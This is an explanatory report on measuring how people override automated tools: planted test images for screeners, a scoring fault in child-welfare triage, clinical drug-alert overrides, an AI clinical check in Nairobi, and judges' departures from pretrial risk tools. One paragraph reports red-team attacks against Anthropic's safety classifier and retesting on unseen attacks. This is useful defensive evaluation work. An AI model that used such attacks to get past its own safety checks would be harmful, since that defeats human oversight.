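Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to compare individual screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. A common rule of thumb is that reliability should be at least 0.7 for a first indication,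 and at least 0.8, preferably 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the person tested.

For most of the period, about 100 plants per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Reliability rose with the number of plants as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Doubling the number of plants from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, 3 percent of them plants, would need about 13 working weeks to see 100 and a full working year to see 390. Few companies would want to wait that long, and the developer's skill could change in the meantime. For most organizations, plants work better for measuring a team or comparing two versions of a screen than for deciding who needs retraining. *Using Threat Image Projection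 Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* adds that scoring individuals fairly also requires a large, representative set of images and an adjustment for each image's difficulty.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the projected images also caught more of these items. On average, though, screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 percent) than of the images. A screener who catches 90 percent of planted images will therefore probably catch less than 90 percent of real threats.

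One reason is that many plants look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, 34 percent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the weapon in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognize these flaws may start searching for them and pay less attention to weapons.

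Repetition can have a similar effect. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, possibly because screeners became more skilled, recognized the images, or both. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, especially the easy ones, when the average approaches 90 percent, because most people then score too well for the test to distinguish between them.

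Automated reviewers can also be tuned too closely to a test, so it helps to hold back some of the planted errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier and shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier against them. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Without the unseen attacks, Anthropic couldn't have known whether the classifier had improved in general or only on the attacks it had been tuned to stop.

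Immediate feedback also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was projected. A developer who refuses a strange command and learns that it wasn't a test could likewise assume the command is safe when it is actually dangerous.

### A natural experiment in Allegheny County

Sometimes a software fault produces wrong answers that nobody planted. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. A worker considers the call, the score and the family's records, then decides whether to "screen in" the case for investigation. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

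The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls where the worker had no choice.

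Workers did not simply follow the tool, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Of the families investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15 percent of the rest, so the workers' extra suspicion seems to have been justified.

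Workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They screened in 66 percent of all calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and still screened in 57 percent of those it had flagged by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates.

The workers had not ignored the tool, although ignoring it could have produced some of these results. After its introduction, they screened in 71 percent of the calls that the correct scores placed in the highest-risk group, up from 58 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers avoided many of the tool's errors because they could still see the family's original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired after the tool's introduction might not do as well.

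The fault was a less exact test than a planted error. It didn't affect calls at random, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Workers may also have responded to alarming details in a call without noticing that the score was wrong. Even so, the fault tested trained workers making real decisions about children, and no experiment could ethically have planted false scores in those decisions.

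Other organizations can use their own software faults in a similar way if they kept the output each reviewer saw. After fixing a fault, they can rerun the old cases, find those where the output changes, and compare how often reviewers overrode correct and incorrect outputs that looked the same on screen.

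## Clinical alerts: were the overrides appropriate?

Allegheny County could check its hotline workers' decisions because it eventually learned which scores had been wrong. Hospitals seldom learn which drug alerts were wrong, so when a doctor dismisses one, independent reviewers have to read the patient's chart afterward and judge the decision. The override counts as appropriate if the reviewers, having seen the full case, conclude that the doctor was right.

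### How a chart review works

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. The practices' software warned prescribers when a patient's kidneys might be too weak for a drug or its usual dose. The researchers drew a sample of overridden alerts. Six clinicians wrote criteria for an acceptable override, tried them on 50 cases, and revised them until the clinicians agreed on more than 90 percent.

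Suppose a doctor renews metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose kidney clearance is 48 milliliters a minute, just under the alert's threshold of 50. The doctor overrides the alert and picks the reason "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". A reviewer using the Boston criteria would first look at six months of kidney tests, because a brief dip or a borderline value can justify the override. The reviewer would then search the notes for evidence supporting the doctor's reason, since reasons picked from a menu are often meaningless. Finally, the reviewer would check whether the doctor had already tried a substitute or started with the lowest dose.

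A researcher and a physician reviewed each case, and a third person settled disagreements. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, the same statistic that researchers use to compare human and machine errors:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 90 of 100 overrides appropriate, they would agree on about 82 by chance. If they agree on 86, *κ* is only 0.22, even though 86 percent agreement sounds high. The Boston reviewers reached a *κ* of 0.93.

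Cho and colleagues judged only the overrides. A fuller review covers every alert, checking whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor responded correctly. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), working at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, also assessed an alert's content separately from its relevance to the patient in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*. For example, a warning that two blood thinners are dangerous together is correct but irrelevant to a patient who is switching from one to the other.

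### Why the results vary so much

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, with average override rates ranging from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The review's tables give the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate for only 15 of the studies. That share ranged from 29.4 percent in the Boston kidney study to 100 percent among outpatients in a study of severe-allergy alerts. Among inpatients in the allergy study, it was 83.9 percent.

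The individual results that Poly and colleagues list also differ widely by type of alert:

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| High dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Risk in older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Much of this spread comes from differences in the alerts rather than in the doctors. In the earlier hospital example, doctors overrode 360 of 400 displayed alerts, and 340 of those overrides (94 percent) were appropriate. A doctor who overrode all 400 without reading any would still have been right 350 times, or about 88 percent of the time. If the hospital then removed 200 of the pointless alerts, that doctor would be right only 75 percent of the time. A hospital that improves its alerts this way should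 therefore expect its share of appropriate overrides to fall, even if its doctors are no more careless than before.

Two studies by Wong and colleagues, both included in the review, show the reverse in the intensive care units of one Boston hospital. In the first, reviewers judged 27 percent of kidney-alert overrides appropriate. In the second, after the hospital had replaced its own software with a commercial system, they judged 87.5 percent appropriate. The share rose because the alerts had become worse. About half of the newly overridden kidney alerts were clinically insignificant warnings about electrolytes such as potassium, which the old software hadn't flagged.

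Reviewers' criteria matter too. Poly and colleagues list two studies of drug-interaction alerts for outpatients from 2009 to 2011. In both, doctors overrode about 60 percent of the alerts. Reviewers accepted 12 percent of the interaction overrides in the study by Nanji and colleagues, but 338 of 496, or 68.2 percent, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*. That study sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, which probably would have lowered its figure rather than raised it. The gap most likely reflects different standards for an acceptable override, though the alerts may also have differed.

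Some extreme results come from unusual samples. The 0 percent figure for drug interactions comes from a study that included only overrides where clinicians chose "inaccurate warning" as the reason, so it doesn't describe interaction overrides as a whole.

### Kidney alerts in Boston

From 2009 to 2011, 584 prescribers in the Boston practices received 4,120 kidney alerts and overrode 78.2 percent of them. Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged 85 appropriate, or 29.4 percent. Forty of the prescribers, fewer than 7 percent, received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of those they received. The other 544 overrode an average of 70 percent.

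The sample came only from prescribers with more than 20 alerts, so the 29.4 percent figure may not apply to the 544 who saw alerts less often. Cho and colleagues suggest concentrating on the small group responsible for most of the volume. That would be efficient, but the 25 most frequent overriders in the sample were right almost as often (28.4 percent) as the other ten (31.6 percent). They made more mistakes mainly because they overrode more alerts.

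Among 250 overrides by physicians and nurse practitioners, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Prescribers gave this reason 180 times, and reviewers judged 58 of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance is weak evidence of safety if the patient's kidneys are getting worse. Reviewers accepted 36 percent of overrides for renewed prescriptions but only two of 43 for new ones.

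Metformin, the drug that appeared most often, accounted for 116 of the 250 overrides, and reviewers judged 80 of those inappropriate. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), later required new labels that expanded metformin's use in some patients with reduced kidney function. If all 80 had been acceptable under the newer labels, the share of appropriate overrides among the 250 would have risen from 30 to 62 percent. The real change would be smaller, because some patients' kidney function was probably too poor under either standard. The reviewers were right to apply the rules of the time, but a low share of appropriate overrides under those rules doesn't establish that the prescriptions were dangerous.

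### Emergency alerts in Seoul

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, assessed whether the alert and the doctor's response were appropriate in 382 cases from a Seoul emergency department. The alerts appeared as text beside the order, and doctors could continue without clicking anything or giving a reason.

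| | Right response | Wrong response | Undecidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |

Only 7.3 percent of the alerts were relevant. The doctors responded correctly in 92.4 percent of cases, but this is no better than ignoring every alert, which would have been correct in 354 of the 382 cases, or 92.7 percent. The doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

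The table also includes mistakes that doctors made by following alerts, which a review of overrides would miss. Park and colleagues counted 355 overrides, which leaves 27 cases in which doctors changed an order because of an alert. The change was right in 13 cases and wrong in eight, and the reviewers couldn't decide on the other six. Following an alert was therefore much more likely to be a mistake than overriding one, though 27 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

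The hospital's log classified 182 of the 382 cases as not overridden. But Park and colleagues also counted an override if a doctor ordered the same prescription for the same patient within 48 hours, and at least 155 of the 182 met that definition. The 48-hour rule may be too strict, because a new test result could justify ordering the drug again. Still, a canceled order in a log doesn't prove that the doctor accepted the warning.

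The 7.3 percent comes from only 20 of the department's alerts. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. The Boston practices, by contrast, had switched off alerts for mild kidney problems, so the alerts that remained were more likely to matter. This difference helps explain why about 96 percent of the overrides in Seoul were appropriate, compared with 29.4 percent in Boston.

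The Seoul reviewers also disagreed often. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was right. With only 28 relevant alerts, changing a few judgments could noticeably alter the finding that doctors missed more than half of them.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

An inappropriate override does not always harm the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* identifies the dangers that inappropriate overrides created, including the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure in 28.5 percent of cases and of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction, in 21.5 percent. These figures count patients exposed to a risk, not patients who were injured.

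Poly and colleagues found five studies that looked for actual harm, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. The most detailed results come from the second of Wong and colleagues' intensive care studies, which covered six units in 2016 and 2017. These are the numbers of definite or possible adverse drug events per 100 overrides:

| Alert type | After appropriate overrides | After inappropriate overrides |
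|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| High dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Risk in older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Overall, as reported | 2.74 | 16.5 |

The overall figures are simple averages of the five rows, so a few dozen dose alerts count as much as the interaction alerts, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. The interaction row is the best guide, and it still shows nearly six times as many events after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

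The harm is less certain than it appears in the table. Of the 56 events that Wong and colleagues identified, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. Many were abnormal heart tracings, which signal a risk of dangerous heart rhythms but aren't injuries in the ordinary sense. However, the people judging whether a patient had been harmed didn't know whether the override had been appropriate, so this couldn't have influenced them.

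Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. This is weaker evidence of harm, because a longer stay gives doctors more opportunities to override alerts. Sicker patients may also need riskier drugs, and adjusting for a general severity score can't fully correct for that.

Wong and colleagues' other studies support the same conclusion but rest on few adverse events. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes the earlier intensive care study, which drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a separate study in which almost 90 percent of overrides were appropriate. For that study, Poly and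 colleagues report 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

Judging from these studies, reviewers probably identify the more dangerous overrides. The studies don't establish how many injuries a hospital would prevent by stopping those overrides, because the patients would often have needed another drug with risks of its own.

### A language-model safety check in Nairobi

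Most of these alerts come from fixed rules about drugs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader tool at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged.

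Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. For those without it, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit, such as the diagnosis or treatment, was red.

At the start of the study, about 35 to 40 percent of visits ended in red, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and among those for whom the tool ran silently, so displaying the alerts made little difference at first. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts and was still 40 percent among the others. Without the silent comparison, Penda might have credited the tool with all the visits that didn't end in red.

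In between, Penda found that alerts were arriving too late, and its engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after sending patients to collect their medicine, so coaches asked them to record decisions as they made them. From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and Penda told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

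The improvement also varied between clinicians. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20 percent of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again toward the end, which Korom and colleagues suggest may reflect general disengagement.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance.

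The physicians' ratings also show how far to trust the colors:

| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Red alerts were useful warnings, but the physicians found no clinically meaningful error in about a third of the treatments left in red, and they found one in a third of those marked green. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes included an explanation that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

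Zero is therefore a poor target for the left-in-red rate. A clinician who never leaves a visit in red may be fixing every real problem or giving in to every alert, and peer comparisons reward both. The physicians found no type of error that was more common with the tool, which suggests that harmful deference wasn't widespread. But they saw only the written record, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes.

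Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (*κ* between 0.22 and 0.29). They didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of the tool's effect than to have created it. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

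One death during the first month shows why a log should record what appeared on the screen. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgments, and red alerts weren't reliably visible, so Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them.

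### Hindsight and the reviewers' own standards

A reviewer who reads a chart months later may know about a test result that arrived the day after the override, or about the patient's later collapse. Knowing either can make a reasonable decision look careless. The remedy is to show reviewers only what was in the record when the alert appeared, and to have different people assess the outcome.

Charts also leave things out. A doctor may have phoned a specialist or arranged a blood test without noting it. Cho and colleagues sometimes found no evidence in the chart for the reason a prescriber had given, which could mean the reason was false or nobody had written the evidence down. Asking a sample of doctors about their overrides within a day or two would help show which, though doctors may defend decisions they barely remember.

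Detailed criteria make reviewers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, where reviewers mostly applied criteria set in advance. It was much lower in Nairobi, where physicians judged the overall quality of a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers who apply a threshold of 50 will agree about nearly every metformin prescription, even if the threshold is too cautious. An auditor can test how much the criteria matter by scoring the same cases under a stricter and a more lenient version.

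An auditor can use blind review to find alerts that doctors wrongly accepted as well as those they wrongly overrode. The auditor mixes accepted and overridden alerts, hides what the doctor did, and asks reviewers whether the original order should have changed.

Because accepted alerts are usually scarce, the auditor may need to sample them more heavily and then adjust the results. Suppose doctors override 90 percent of alerts, and the auditor reviews 200 overridden and 200 accepted ones. Reviewers find mistakes in 20 of the overrides and 60 of the acceptances. The raw error rate is 20 percent, but weighting each group by its share of the log gives 12 percent. In every 1,000 alerts, about 90 would be wrongly overridden and 30 wrongly accepted.

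## Judges and risk tools: departure rates and their results

Hospitals can check both the alerts their doctors accepted and the ones they overrode, because a patient's chart exists either way. Courts can check a pretrial decision only when the judge releases the defendant, by seeing whether the person returns to court and whether the police arrest them again. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

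### What a pretrial tool recommends

A pretrial risk tool uses facts such as a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge to estimate how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again before trial. It turns the estimate into a recommendation, which the judge can usually ignore. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a tool in a large mid-Atlantic US city that gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for defendants with the top new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases, and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins.

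New York City's tool predicts only whether defendants will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examines 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance, which requires no bail or supervision, for 88 percent of defendants. For the rest, it either advised against such release or recommended that the judge consider every option.

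### Separate rates for release and detention

A court should calculate separate departure rates for release and detention recommendations. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed from 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations. The combined rate of 18 percent hides that they rejected most recommendations to detain. In 1,000 cases, they jailed about 100 people the tool would have released and released about 86 it would have jailed. The court can find out how the 86 behaved after release, but it can't find out how the 100 would have behaved because they were in jail. New York's "consider all options" cases belong in neither rate, because any decision is consistent with that advice.

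Departure rates also depend on what counts as release. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge did so for only 37 percent of them.

| Place | Recommendation | What counts as a departure | Departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | The defendant stays in jail | 12% |
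| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | The defendant gets out before trial | 54% |
| Kentucky | Release without money bail | The judge requires money or detains the defendant | 63% (median judge) |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | The judge does anything else | 70% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | The judge sets bail or detains the defendant | 41% |

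The fivefold difference between the departure rates in Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city overstates how much more often judges in Kentucky departed from the tool's advice, because the two rates use different definitions. If a judge in the city sets bail and the defendant pays it, Angelova and colleagues count the case as a release, although the tool never recommends money bail. About 37 percent of released defendants had such conditions, so under Kentucky's definition, the city's departure rate would be much higher than 12 percent. In New York, the two rates differ mainly because judges often chose supervised release, which is stricter than the tool's advice but keeps the defendant out of jail.

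None of these rates shows whether the judges looked at the tool. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that New York's judges may have ignored it and happened to agree with it in most misdemeanor cases. In Pennsylvania, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool. The reasons were organizational, including counties' different customs for pre-sentence investigations. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized that tool, so the judges didn't ignore it out of a general aversion to algorithms.

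To check whether judges use a tool, researchers can compare defendants just above and just below the score at which its recommendation changes. These defendants are nearly alike, so a sudden change in decisions at that score suggests that judges are responding to the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges there were clearly using the tool, even though they often overrode it.

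### How much judges differ

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, found that judges differed widely in how often they followed a tool's recommendation to release a defendant. Fifteen percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Those who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and district also helped predict how often they followed it, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they knew about the judges.

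Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This comparison avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those who stayed in jail. If the stricter judges had prevented much crime by jailing more people, their defendants should have reoffended less.

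Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed it more, they could release more people and reduce these disparities without harming public safety. This inference is reasonable but assumes that the groups of judges had similar defendants and that the stricter judges would choose the additional people to release as well as their colleagues do.

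### Estimating outcomes for people who stayed in jail

The RAND comparison indicates whether strictness improves results, but not whether a judge picks the right people to release. Suppose a judge overrides ten detention recommendations and three of the released defendants miss court. The judge may still have chosen the ten safest people in a risky group. Finding out requires comparing the judge's choices with the tool's, including people the tool would have released but the judge jailed. That comparison is hard because the data include results only for defendants a judge released, a problem researchers usually call "selective labels".

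Using only the released defendants would give a biased answer. If judges are good at spotting dangerous people whom the tool has scored as safe, they will jail many of them, and the "safe" defendants who are released will make the whole "safe" group look safer than it was.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the city's system for assigning cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got among those on duty at similar times. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in results to the judges. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

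The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a risk score and take everyone at or below it. For each judge, plot the share of this group the judge released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates how often the whole group would have missed court or been rearrested if judges had released everyone.
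3. Repeat this for other scores. The results show how the tool would have performed at any release rate if the city had released people in order of their scores, starting with the lowest.

Suppose judges who release 80 percent of a group see misconduct from 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see 13 percent. Extending this trend to a 100 percent release rate gives an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group. The estimate is more reliable if some judges release nearly everyone, as many in this city did, because the trend then doesn't have to be extended as far.

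The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

difference = the judge's misconduct rate − the tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate separates skill from strictness. If the judge overrides the tool only to release more people, and keeps its ranking of who is safest, the difference in their results is zero. Signal detection also separates the two, but it needs cases with known answers.

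At a release rate of just over 80 percent, the tool's estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent. A judge with the same release rate and a 17 percent misconduct rate would be 3.2 points worse than the tool, and one with a 12 percent rate would be 1.8 points better. Releasing people at random would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7 percent, the estimate for all defendants.

### What the comparison found

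On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The finding about random choice is the most striking and the least certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 97 percent of judges, compared with about 78 to 100 percent for the share who did worse than the tool. The finding is also weak evidence that the tool is good, because the tool's advantage over random choice was less than a percentage point at a release rate of 80 percent. Any system that jails only a fifth of defendants has limited room to lower the misconduct rate among the rest.

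The city's judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released missed court or were rearrested. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to 14.7 percent. The number of failures would probably still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, which would make them safer on average than those released. But the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups could have been equally risky.

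Judges might have been pursuing goals the tool wasn't designed for. To check, the researchers counted only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only new violent arrests, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool. Within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent did worse.

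The judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't already available to the tool. They generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, usually with no prosecutor present. A judge who questions the defendant and hears from both lawyers might add more, so the 90 percent figure may not apply to every court.

### Skilled and unskilled judges override equally often

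Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how often judges overrode the tool and whether their overrides helped. Judges whose overrides helped released people at almost the same rate as the other judges at every level of risk. A court administrator who ranked these judges by how often they overrode the tool would therefore learn almost nothing about who was using it well.

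Luck explains only part of the difference in performance. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half was expected to do about 0.7 points worse in the second. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones were good. A court could use the method to find out that some of its judges are adding mistakes, but the method would be a poor basis for disciplining a particular judge.

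Experience, political affiliation and a background as a prosecutor didn't predict performance, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The main difference seems to have been how judges used information outside the tool. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, which were weak predictors of misconduct, and more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. The weaker judges also set money bail more often, and used supervision and conditions related to drugs and alcohol less often.

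The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After police arrested a different defendant who was free awaiting trial for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. An auditor could check whether departures in an override log also become more common after an alarming but unrelated case.

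### Kentucky after its 2011 law

Before June 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers could tell a judge over the phone whether a risk tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk, but the rating came with no recommendation. A new law that month required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for anyone rated below high. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

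Following the law would have required a large change from judges. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of all defendants without money bail. The cutoff between moderate and high risk was 14 points on a 24-point scale. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A high departure rate was likely from the start, however well the tool predicted risk, because the legislature had used the cutoff to push judges toward leniency.

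The American Constitution Society reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent, when full compliance by judges would have raised it by 37 points. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study the policy, drew attention to the gap between how such tools should work and how judges use them. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

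The decline looks like policy drift, but a change to the tool could account for some of it. According to Albright's data, Kentucky used a single fixed scoring formula only until June 2013, so an auditor would need to separate departures under each version.

### Whether recommendations protect judges from blame

Most judges already had the risk levels before Kentucky's law, so even their partial response to it is hard to explain if tools work only by informing judges. Albright argues that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with the state if someone they released commits a crime. Judges don't face similar criticism for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody can see the mistake.

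In Albright's model, a judge chooses the option with the lower expected burden on the judge. For release without money bail, that burden is the probability of misconduct multiplied by the blame for it. For money bail, it is the probability that the defendant will stay in jail multiplied by the judge's reluctance to jail someone. Suppose the probability of misconduct is 20 percent and the blame is 3 units, so the burden of release is 0.6. If money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail and the judge's reluctance is 1 unit, the burden of bail is 0.5, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation lowers the blame to 2 units, the burden of release falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses release, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

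Albright compared about 131,000 decisions from before and after the law took effect. Low- and moderate-risk defendants received the new recommendation, while high-risk defendants got none and served as a comparison group. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for the groups that received it. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before the law required it, but Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

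Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, so the tool can't have given judges much new information.

These results fit with the small rise in releases because many defendants who receive money bail pay it. If a judge stops requiring money from these defendants, the bail decision changes, but they would have been released anyway.

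Albright makes a good case that recommendations do more than inform judges, but the evidence that they work by reducing blame is weaker. Two other influences would produce the same increase. The law also required judges to give a reason for departing, which made agreeing slightly easier, and some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes.

Elections provide more direct evidence about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little. A fall in the departure rate before an election may therefore reflect caution about voters rather than greater trust in the tool.

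### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment is a widely used pretrial tool that scores people using their age and eight facts about their charges and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial of it in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They believe it was the first real-world randomized trial of such a tool's effect on judges. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the scores and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

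The counts from the first year show how little difference this made:

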